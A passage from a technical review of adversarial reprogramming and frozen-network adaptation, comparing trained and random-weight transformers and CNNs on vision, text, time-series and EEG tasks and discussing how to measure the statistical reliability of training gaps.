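Lu and colleagues froze GPT-2's attention layers and its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. For each new task, they trained a linear input layer, which turns each piece of data into a vector, and the vectors that mark each piece's position. They also trained the scale and shift in the layer normalisation ("layer norms") and a linear output layer. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the trained parts made up less than 0.1 per cent of the network. The output layer reads only the last position, so the frozen attention layers have to bring information there from the rest of the input.

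In the bit memory task, the network receives five long strings of bits, then one of them again with about half its bits hidden, and has to restore the full string. In ListOps, it has to compute the result of nested operations on lists of digits. The protein task has 1,195 possible answers. The "rescaled" column shows the control that Raghu and colleagues used, in which the random weights match the trained ones in scale.

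| Task | Random | Random, rescaled | Trained on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit memory | 75.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Comparing two bit strings | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ListOps | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.4 |
| MNIST | 91.7 | 97.2 | 98.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.7 | 56.5 | 68.2 |
| CIFAR-10, one grey pixel at a time | 36.1 | 33.1 | 38.6 |
| Protein folds | 9.3 | 11.0 | 12.7 |

On two of these tasks, the random transformer seems to have added nothing. Its MNIST score matches the 92 per cent that a linear classifier gets from the pixels. In bit memory, copying the visible bits and guessing the others would give 75 per cent.

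Lu and colleagues concluded that a better choice of random weights can't replace language training. That holds for the photographs, where rescaling the weights made the results worse. But on the other four tasks with a gap, rescaling closed at least half of it, and all of it in bit memory. The content of the training data also mattered little for digits. When Lu and colleagues froze a transformer trained only on the bit memory task, it reached 97.8 per cent on MNIST, almost the same as GPT-2.

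*Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (Rothermel, Li and colleagues, 2021) disputed Lu and colleagues' main claim, that a frozen GPT-2 does about as well as a transformer trained entirely on the new task. It traced that result to untuned learning rates. With tuned rates, pretrained transformers matched or beat training from scratch on every task, but only when the whole network was trained. The objection doesn't concern the random frozen transformer, but that control may also have been at a disadvantage, because Lu and colleagues gave it the same learning rate as GPT-2.

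### How the trained parts change the gap

Lu and colleagues also trained the parts in different combinations, which shows how much each one helps a random network.

| Parts trained | MNIST, trained | MNIST, random | CIFAR-10, trained | CIFAR-10, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 23 | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| Output layer and position vectors | 93 | 34 | 38 | 21 |
| Output and input layers | 85 | 28 | 53 | 24 |
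| Output layer and layer norms | 96 | 83 | 54 | 46 |
| All four parts | 98 | 92 | 68 | 62 |

The combination of output layer and position vectors comes closest to the 2018 attack. The position vectors are the same for every image and are added to the input, as the frame around the digit was. With this combination, the trained transformer reached 93 per cent on MNIST and the random one reached 34 per cent. The attacker here also has a trained output layer, which Elsayed and colleagues did not use.

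The layer norms help the random network most. In GPT-2 they contain about 37,000 trainable parameters across all twelve layers. Their shifts work much like the learned biases that Williams and colleagues studied, which give more control over deep layers than an input program does. The 6-point gap therefore probably greatly underestimates the gap for adversarial reprogramming.

A separate test in the same paper conflicts with this. On CIFAR-10 with frozen layer norms, the trained transformer scored 61.5 per cent and the random one 55.0, compared with 53 and 24 in the table. Lu and colleagues say they trained only the input and output layers in both tests, so the two pairs of figures can't both be right. Perhaps they also trained the position vectors in the separate test. If so, a learned input with an output layer can bring a random transformer fairly close to a trained one on photographs.

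### Training only the embeddings

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas froze everything inside a random two-layer transformer, including the layer norms. They trained only the input vectors for tokens and positions, and the output layer that turns the final vector into a score for each token. The tasks were addition modulo 199, finding the value that follows a given marker in a list, adding ten-digit numbers, and checking whether parentheses balance. The table gives median accuracy over ten draws.

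| Task | Output layer only | Input vectors only | Both | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.4 | 1.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Finding a value | 17.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 27.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balancing parentheses | 92.3 | 100 | 100 | 92.3 |

Training the input vectors alone is close to using an adversarial program with a fixed label map, since the output layer stays random. This was enough to make a random transformer answer perfectly on three of the four tasks. Each token has the same vector wherever it appears, so the program can't add the digits or find the marker by itself, and the random layers must be doing that. The parentheses task is a weaker test, because a trained output layer alone gets 92.3 per cent.

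On modular addition, optimising the input vectors let the network answer 68.3 per cent of the training sums correctly, but only 1.2 per cent of new ones. The optimiser had memorised sums, and it found a general method only when it could also adjust the output layer.

The experiment cannot measure a training gap, because none of the transformers had learned a different task before the researchers froze it. The last column is for networks trained directly on the task in question.

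The random transformer also has to be wide. With vectors of 16 numbers instead of 1,024, training only the two ends gave 26.6 per cent accuracy on ten-digit addition, while training the whole network gave 67.5 per cent. Zhong and Andreas found that the learned vectors confine the network's activity to a small number of directions, in which the random layers already compute something useful. This confinement suits tasks that need few dimensions. It is also consistent with Liu and colleagues' proof that a wide random transformer can imitate a much smaller one.

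The random transformer does badly when it has a lot to store. On a task that required memorising arbitrary answers to pairs of numbers, it got 4.5 per cent right, while a fully trained transformer got 80.5 per cent. On a collection of simple stories, a random transformer with about 10 million trained parameters predicted the text roughly as well as a fully trained one with 0.7 million.

### Do language models help with forecasting?

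Jin, Wang and colleagues (2023) described their forecasting system, *Time-LLM*, as a way of reprogramming a language model. The system takes the last 512 values of a series, such as electricity use, cuts them into short patches and turns each patch into a vector. A trained attention layer rewrites each vector as a mixture of "text prototypes", which are learned mixtures of the language model's word vectors. A written description of the data goes in front of these vectors. The combined input passes through LLaMA, a 32-layer language model from Meta, and a trained linear layer turns the outputs into a forecast. The trained parts have fewer than 6.6 million parameters, about 0.2 per cent of LLaMA's total. LLaMA stays frozen, including its layer norms.

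Time-LLM had the lowest error on most of eight standard datasets, although its mean squared error was on average only 1.4 per cent below that of PatchTST, a transformer designed for forecasting. Jin and colleagues also tried a shortened LLaMA and GPT-2, and both did worse, but their main tests include no version with random weights. Two later papers, *Adapting Large Language Models for Time Series Modeling* (2025) and *Semantic-Enhanced Time-Series Forecasting via Large Language Models* (2025), also compare several pretrained models with one another. Such comparisons can't show whether learning from text was necessary.

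Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, removed the language model from Time-LLM and two similar systems, OneFitsAll and CALF. The patches then went straight to the output layer, which makes this a program-only control. They also replaced the language model with a single attention layer or a single transformer block, but trained both replacements on the forecasting data, so neither is an untrained control.

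In each of the 26 comparisons, covering 13 datasets and two error measures, at least one of the three simpler versions beat Time-LLM. Choosing the best of three favours the simpler versions. Compared with only the version without the language model, Time-LLM lost 16 times, won 9 times and tied once. That version also trained much faster, taking about two minutes on a weather dataset instead of 50 hours.

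Part of the dispute is whether the critics ran Time-LLM properly. On one dataset, Tan and colleagues got a squared error of 0.356 with it, while Jin and colleagues had published 0.329. Against the published squared errors, the version without a language model would have done better on only one of the eight shared datasets. However, a second group also failed to match the published figures. *Understanding Why Large Language Models Can Be Ineffective in Time Series Analysis* (Zheng, Yue and colleagues, 2024) reports an error of 0.361 on the dataset where Tan and colleagues got 0.356.

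The untrained control gave a less negative result than either group's conclusions suggest. Tan and colleagues used it only on CALF, and write that random weights had no impact on forecasting. Their main evidence is a version of CALF that started from random weights and was then fully trained. When the pretrained and random weights were both kept frozen, the pretrained weights gave lower errors on seven of eight datasets, though by 3 per cent at most.

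In Zheng, Yue and colleagues' table, a random version of Time-LLM has a lower squared error than the original on five of eight datasets, although they write that it beat the original on every dataset. They also trained the layer norms in the random LLaMA, whereas the original keeps them frozen, which gave the random version an advantage. OneFitsAll is a fairer test because both versions train the layer norms. There, the version with trained weights had the lower error on five of eight datasets, by about 15 per cent on two of them.

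### The defence of 2026

Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, argued that the critics' tests were too small and too narrow. They trained on 55 datasets together, then tested on ten of these and on seven datasets not used in training. In one of their two designs, GPT-2 stays frozen, and training changes only the layers that encode the patches, match them to word vectors and produce the forecast. The table shows squared errors for a few of the datasets, so lower is better.

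| Dataset | No language model | Random GPT-2 | Trained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.377 | 0.416 | 0.401 |
| Electricity | 0.158 | 0.184 | 0.168 |
| Exchange rates | 0.385 | 0.426 | 0.332 |
| Wind (new) | 1.447 | 1.655 | 1.015 |
| NASDAQ (new) | 1.854 | 1.955 | 0.735 |

Trained GPT-2 had a lower squared error than random GPT-2 on all 17 datasets. Random GPT-2 did worse than using no language model on 15 of them. Qiu and colleagues also trained a small router to send each patch either through GPT-2 or around it. On the new datasets, the router sent 65 to 84 per cent of patches through the trained weights, but only 14 to 26 per cent through random weights.

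Trained GPT-2 did better than no language model on 12 datasets, including six of the seven new ones, and worse on five. Four of those five are standard benchmarks that the critics had used. The two sides therefore disagree partly because they tested on different data.

It is less clear what the trained weights contribute. The input also includes a written description of the dataset and its statistics. Random weights presumably make that text useless, and without the language model the text can't affect the forecast at all. Qiu and colleagues found that leaving out the text made forecasts worse, especially on new datasets. Some of the training gap may therefore arise because trained GPT-2 can use the description, rather than because it processes the numbers much better. Running all three versions without the text would show how much of the gap the description explains.

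*Context-Aware Probabilistic Modeling with LLM for Multimodal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) also tested random weights and removing the language model. Its results favour pretrained weights, particularly when the data combines numbers and text. Reviewers still disagreed in August 2026. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and warns that removing the language model while changing other parts tests a different system. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) agrees with the critics, finding little evidence that the language component contributes to the computation.

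### What carries over to attacks on the input alone?

Reprogramming and prompt tuning belong to one family, as Ye and colleagues argue, but its methods differ in how much of the input they can change. This difference seems to matter a great deal when the weights are random.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) used prefix tuning to find out what GPT-2 has learned about language. Prefix tuning puts learned vectors in front of the text, usually at every layer. With random weights, the method did barely better than always giving the most common answer. A separate classifier on top of the random network did better than prefix tuning, but it had no such advantage with trained weights. The researchers suggest that the noise of random weights makes a prefix harder to learn because the prefix has to work through the network's own layers.

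The ten-digit addition result seems to contradict this, because a learned input was enough to make a random transformer do the task perfectly. This may be because Zhong and Andreas could choose a new vector for every token, whereas a prefix leaves the words' own vectors unchanged, and in an untrained network those are random too. The tasks and network sizes also differed, so this explanation is only a guess.

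In principle, a prefix can be enough to reprogram a random transformer. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves this for a transformer with one attention layer whose weights are all random Gaussian, including those in its input and output layers. For any function in a certain class of fairly smooth functions, placing some list of vectors before the input almost surely makes the transformer approximate that function. Longer lists give better approximations. The proof constructs the vectors directly, as Englert and Lazić did for their two-layer network, so it shows that suitable vectors exist but leaves open whether training can find them.

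An outside attacker usually has less freedom than these researchers. A text service accepts words, so the attacker can choose only among the vectors that the model already has for its vocabulary. The results for freely chosen vectors are therefore better treated as an upper limit on what the attacker could achieve. Services also don't let outsiders adjust layer norms, so the high scores of random transformers with trained layer norms are weak evidence about security.

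Visual prompts are learned frames and overlays applied to images. There doesn't seem to be a comparable test of current visual prompting methods on transformers with random weights. *Model Reprogramming Demystified* and *You Only Reprogram Once* report results only for trained networks, and *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* includes random weights only for its two small digit networks.

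## How should a gap be read?

A training gap is the difference between two measured accuracies, and both would change somewhat with another test set or another random network. A floor or ceiling on accuracy can also hide part of the difference. Before crediting a gap to training, a researcher needs to know how large a gap could appear even if training had no effect.

### Would another test set give the same gap?

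The smallest gaps in the text experiments are 2.75 points. With a CNN built for film reviews, Neekhara and colleagues classified 87.00 per cent of 400 Arabic tweets correctly when the victim was trained and 84.25 per cent when it was untrained. That is 348 tweets against 337. If the scores came from two separate sets of 400 tweets, the standard error of the gap (its typical error from the choice of tweets) would be

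√(0.87 × 0.13/400 + 0.8425 × 0.1575/400) ≈ 0.025,

or about 2.5 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval would run from −2.1 to 7.6 points, so the true gap could easily be zero.

Both victims classified the same tweets, though, which allows a more sensitive test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of language model tests, recommends comparing two models question by question. When answers are marked right or wrong, the usual choice is McNemar's test, which uses only the examples that exactly one model gets right. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), for example, compares two methods on 20 problems. One method solves eight that the other misses, and misses one that the other solves. If the two were equally good, each of these nine disagreements would be equally likely to favour either method, and a split at least as uneven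 as 8 to 1 would happen about 4 per cent of the time.

Let b be the number of tweets that only the trained victim gets right, c the number that only the untrained one gets right, and n the total. From the variance that *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) derives for such comparisons,

gap = (b − c)/n, with standard error √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Here b − c is 11, but Neekhara and colleagues don't report b and c separately. If the victims disagreed on only 25 tweets, split 18 to 7, the standard error would be 1.2 points, and a split that uneven would happen by chance about 4 per cent of the time. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 99 tweets, the standard error would be 2.5 points again, and a lead this large would happen by chance about 30 per cent of the time. Without b and c, readers can't tell whether the eleven-tweet lead is modest evidence or almost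 none.

These numbers also determine how large the test set must be. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 2.75 points, a researcher would need about 640 tweets if the victims disagreed as rarely as in the 18-to-7 example, and about 2,550 if their errors were unrelated. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that a common shortcut, adapting a calculator meant for separate samples, gives only about half the required number when the gap is small.

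Text programs add some noise because they draw words at random, so the same tweet can get a different answer on another run. Running each tweet several times and averaging the results would reduce this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that combining such averaging with pairing lets researchers detect differences several times smaller.

A gap that fails these tests doesn't show that the victims are equally good. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), which compares two classifiers of gastrointestinal images, tests equality separately. It chooses a margin of 3 points, treats any smaller difference as unimportant, and tests whether the true difference is within that margin. The tweet result would also fail this test if we treat the samples as independent, because its 90 per cent interval reaches 6.8 points, so there are too few data to show either a difference or equality.

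This source of error is small when the test set is large. In the 2018 digit experiment, the trained ResNet V2 50 scored 1.7 points higher than the untrained one on 10,000 images. The standard error is about 0.3 points even without pairing the results by image, so the gap on new digits would probably be between 1 and 2.4 points. But that range applies only to the two networks and two programs that Elsayed and colleagues tested, and a ResNet with different random weights could have scored quite differently.

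### Would another draw give the same gap?

Englert and Lazić ran every attack on five draws and reported the mean and standard deviation. For the same ResNet V2 50, with a frame around a digit of about the original size, the standard deviation was 2.9 points. Their settings differed from those used in 2018, but if results varied about as much then, another draw could have tripled the 1.7-point gap or reversed it.

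Some of their standard deviations are far larger, up to 45 points. They attribute this to some draws failing outright while the others succeed. They don't list the individual scores, but the mean and standard deviation narrow down the possibilities. The table gives one set of scores that fits each result, where r is the image's share of the frame's width.

| Untrained victim | Task | r | Mean | Standard deviation | Scores that would fit |
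|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | MNIST | 0.31 | 66.4 | 37.4 | Four near 83, one near 0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | MNIST | 0.46 | 51.5 | 45.1 | Three near 84, two near 2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.68 | 32.3 | 44.2 | Two near 81, three near 0 |
| ResNet-50 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.68 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Four at 0, one near 1.2 |

The mean of 51.5 per cent describes the second row poorly. Probably none of the five networks scored near it, so a researcher who had tried only one would have reported either a successful attack or a complete failure. Scores of 95, 93, 60, 5 and 4 would also fit, with almost the same mean and standard deviation, so researchers should publish the score of every draw.

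When results split like this, the mean combines two separate quantities:

mean = s × (mean of the successes) + (1 − s) × (mean of the failures),

where s is the share of draws that succeed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) analyses the success rate and the scores of successful runs separately, for models that learn a task with some random seeds and not with others. For reprogramming, the successes show what an attacker could get by trying several random networks and keeping the best. The success rate shows how many they would have to try.

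The same problem occurs in ordinary training. In *Below the Noise Floor* (2026), a study of small models trained to imitate larger ones, five seeds of one method scored 31.5, 48.7, 62.2, 81.1 and 82.0 per cent. The study therefore lists the number of collapsed runs next to each mean, counting any run below 55 per cent as a collapse. A report on untrained controls could do the same, with a threshold chosen before the experiment.

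Five draws give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If two of five fail, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from 5 to 85 per cent. With eight failures in 20, it narrows to 19 to 64 per cent. If one network in five resists the attack, the attack will still succeed on all five draws about a third of the time. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) argues in general against relying on one run, or on the mean of fewer than ten, when results vary widely.

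Each of Englert and Lazić's runs also started from a new random program, so a failed run doesn't necessarily mean that the network was hard to reprogram. Researchers could repeat the attack on each network where it failed, using several starting programs. If some of these attacks succeed, the search caused the original failure. If they all fail while attacks on other networks continue to succeed, the weights are the more likely cause.

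The variation is much smaller when the attack suits the network. With the digit blended in at v ≈ 0.046, the standard deviations on MNIST were between 0.7 and 3.0 points for five of the six architectures, and 10.0 points for ResNet V2 152. The variation at one setting therefore doesn't reliably predict the variation at another.

### Two studies of brain activity

Two studies from 2026 compare trained and random networks on brain recordings, and both measure how much the random ones vary. Neither uses adversarial reprogramming, but the control is the same.

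In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (October 2026), Jeon, Cho and Suh tested six models trained on EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. They froze each model and fitted a linear classifier to its internal features, then did the same with random weights. For 18 combinations of model and task, they compared two independent draws of the random weights. The two scores differed by 0.030 on average, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The largest difference was 0.115, for LaBraM on the task of distinguishing Alzheimer's patients from healthy people.

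In four further groups of tasks, random weights matched or beat trained weights in 9 of 23 comparisons. Some of the trained models' leads, such as 0.032 in detecting a brain response to an unexpected stimulus, were no larger than the difference one might expect between two draws. The lead of 0.135 in classifying sleep stages was clearly larger.

Jeon and colleagues also trained the whole network on each task, starting from either trained or random weights. On one task, LaBraM's trained weights did worse than random weights by 0.060 with a single seed, but better by 0.059 on average over five seeds. Each seed also changed which patients were in the test set, so some of the variation came from the data. Researchers who report a spread over seeds should therefore say what each seed changed.

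They call a gain clear when its mean exceeds twice its standard deviation over seeds. Of 30 combinations, five gains and one loss met this rule. The rule is strict, because with five seeds the mean must be about four standard errors from zero. By ordinary 95 per cent intervals, seven gains and two losses differed from zero, but only five of these nine still did after correcting for 30 comparisons. The stricter rule suits someone who will run the method once and wants to know whether training is likely to help, while the interval is enough for someone who wants to know whether it helps on average.

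The study also found that picking the best internal layer by its test score gave a score 0.034 higher on average than picking the layer on validation data. The same error can occur in reprogramming if someone picks the best digit size or blending weight from a table of test results. The bias favours whichever victim had more settings to choose from.

In the other study, the gap was much larger than the variation between draws. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, used image networks to predict people's brain responses to photographs, measured in a scanner. They first identified the patterns of response that recurred when a person saw the same photograph again. They then scored each network from 0 to 1 by how much of these patterns its predictions covered. Networks trained on ImageNet scored 0.177 higher than random ones, whose average had a standard deviation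 of 0.027 across four seeds.

That average hides large differences between architectures:

| Architecture | Trained | Random, mean of four draws | Gap | Standard deviation between draws | Standard deviation / gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.727 | 0.623 | 0.104 | 0.059 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.776 | 0.582 | 0.194 | 0.061 | 0.32 |
| VGG-16 | 0.720 | 0.568 | 0.152 | 0.053 | 0.35 |
| Vision transformer | 0.770 | 0.513 | 0.258 | 0.005 | 0.02 |

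For the vision transformer, one draw would have been enough. For ResNet-18, a single draw could have given a gap anywhere from 0.055 to 0.176, although even the best random network scored below the trained one. The overall figure of 0.027 is smaller than three of the four standard deviations because averaging over architectures cancels some of the variation. The published confidence interval for the gap, 0.162 to 0.192, leaves out the variation between draws, since Nakamura and colleagues calculated it by resampling people and brain regions.

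### What does a score below chance mean?

The untrained ResNet-50 in the table of draws averaged 0.2 per cent accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, far below the 10 per cent expected from guessing among the ten equally common classes or always choosing the same one. This is probably because the network still has 1,000 outputs, and nearly all its predictions landed on the 990 that do not correspond to any class in the new task.

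A program that scores 0.2 per cent has failed to steer the images to the permitted classes. Elsayed and colleagues' worst results, 11.4 and 10.3 per cent on digits, were milder failures because their programs had at least done that, even if every image went to the same class.

Researchers can tell how serious such a failure is by scoring the victim again using only the highest of the ten permitted outputs. If accuracy rises well above 10 per cent, the victim was separating the images, but unused classes were scoring higher than the permitted ones. Training the program with a loss that compares only the permitted classes might then fix the problem. If accuracy stays near 10 per cent, training has probably not produced a useful program.

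Scores this low also distort the summary figures. If two draws in five fail, the mean is 4 points lower when the failures score 0 than when they score 10, although the attack is equally useless either way. If guessing is used as the floor, the share reached without training becomes negative, as if the random network had destroyed information. Listing these draws as failures avoids both problems.

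The size of a gap can mislead even when the untrained victim scores at chance. An untrained victim can't do much worse than guessing if its predictions stay within the permitted classes, so the largest possible gap is about 50 points on a balanced two-class task and 90 on a ten-class one. The untrained LSTMs scored 50.00 to 51.50 per cent on the tweets, so their gaps of 33 to 38 points were close to the largest possible given the trained victims' scores. Because the limits differ between tasks, comparing these gaps with gaps of 80 points on digits would be meaningless.

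### What happens near the ceiling?

On surnames, the trained CNN scored 99.22 per cent and the untrained one 93.06. This gap of about 6 points is a ninefold difference in errors, since the untrained network got 63 of the 909 names wrong and the trained one got 7 wrong. Nearer the middle of the scale, a gap of about the same size can be a much smaller proportional drop in errors. The vision transformer's gap on the DNA task H3 was 5.6 points, but training removed only about a quarter of its errors.

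The contrast is clear in the odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one, which rose from about 13 to 129 on surnames and from 3.4 to 4.7 on H3. Points are useful for counting how many more names a service will classify correctly, while odds are better for comparing tasks whose scores are at different levels.

Error ratios are imprecise when there are few errors. The trained victim made only seven, so the 95 per cent interval for the ninefold ratio runs from about 4 to 20, if we treat the two sets of errors as independent. The real uncertainty is probably greater because the surname data seems to contain many repeated names, and one difficult name could account for several errors.

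The ceiling can also be well below 100 per cent. Networks trained directly on the tweets reached 87.25 to 88.75 per cent, so the reprogrammed CNN, at 87.00, had little room to improve. The untrained victim reached 84.25, so the gap would have been only 4.5 points even if the trained victim had matched the best of those networks.

### What each pattern allows

Most results in this literature fit one of five patterns, each with several possible explanations. The last column gives the test most likely to tell those explanations apart.

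| Pattern | Possible explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained at the floor | No good program exists; the optimiser missed it; badly scaled weights or inactive normalisation erase the input | Check accuracy on the training data, then repair the normalisation, rescale the weights and search harder |
| Untrained near trained | The random architecture is good enough; the program does the task alone; both scores are near the ceiling | Run the program-only control, then try a harder task |
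| Untrained below the program-only control | The random layers lose information; the fixed label map can't read it | Train an output layer on the untrained victim |
| Draws split into successes and failures | Some random networks have no good program; the optimiser succeeds only from some starting points | Attack the failed draws again from new starting programs |
| Untrained above trained | The trained victim interferes with the program; the settings favour the untrained one; the draw was lucky | Tune the attack for both victims, add draws, then try a task the program can't do alone |

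A result can fit two rows. For example, the untrained LSTM on surnames was probably at the floor and also far below the classifier standing in for the program alone. It then makes sense to start with the easiest test. Accuracy on the training data takes almost no extra work to record, but Elsayed and colleagues report it only for their trained victims. Readers therefore can't check whether the programs for the random networks failed even on the digits they were trained on.

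### Why doesn't a large gap prove that learned features are reused?

Training changes many things about a network at once. It gives the weights a workable scale, fills in the normalisation statistics, makes gradients more useful and produces features such as edge detectors. A large gap shows that some of these changes helped the attack, but not which ones.

Elsayed and colleagues found that random networks scored low and that the programs for these networks looked different from those for trained ones. Badly scaled random weights, an explanation they raised, could account for both observations.

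Later results show that much or all of a gap can disappear while the network stays untrained. The untrained ResNet V2 101's accuracy on digits rose from 18 to 78 per cent, probably in large part because of the repaired normalisation, and rescaling the random weights of a frozen GPT-2 closed the whole gap on bit memory. After only the first comparison, a researcher could have credited either gap to learned features.

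Neekhara and colleagues also argued that the program exploits what the victim had learned, because their white-box attacks on trained text classifiers always beat the one-layer CNN. But attacks on four of their untrained victims beat that CNN too. Beating it shows that the program and victim together do more than a small classifier, but it can't show that the extra accuracy comes from training.

A gap would be better evidence if it remained after researchers repaired the untrained victim's normalisation, gave it the trained weights in shuffled order, and tuned the attack against it equally well. Researchers could then look for the features directly by switching off the trained victim's units one at a time, finding those that the reprogrammed task depends on most, and checking whether they respond to recognisable patterns in photographs.

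### Why doesn't a small gap prove that training is irrelevant?

With the same trained weights, the vision transformer had a gap of 0.14 points when sorting news stories and 41 points on Splice, a DNA task. The program could sort the news stories almost by itself, so the small gap there did not indicate how large the gap would be on a harder task.

Networks with equal scores can also compute differently. Nakamura and colleagues found 29 cases in which a trained and a random network of the same architecture predicted brain responses with accuracies within 0.01 of each other. In 21 of them, the trained network covered more of the recurring response patterns, by a margin larger than the usual difference between two people's brains. A trained victim might likewise match a random one on digits after reprogramming but make different errors, and could then do better on a task where those errors matter.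 The counts b and c from the paired test would give a first indication of whether the errors differ, because two victims with equal accuracy can still disagree on many examples.

The gap also depends on how the network is used. When Jeon and colleagues froze LUNA, one of the EEG models, and fitted a linear classifier, it was no worse than its random version on the Alzheimer's task. When they trained the whole network, the version that started from random weights outperformed the pretrained one by 0.29, and it still did better at each of three learning rates applied to both. So a small gap under one method doesn't rule out a large gap, in either direction, under another.
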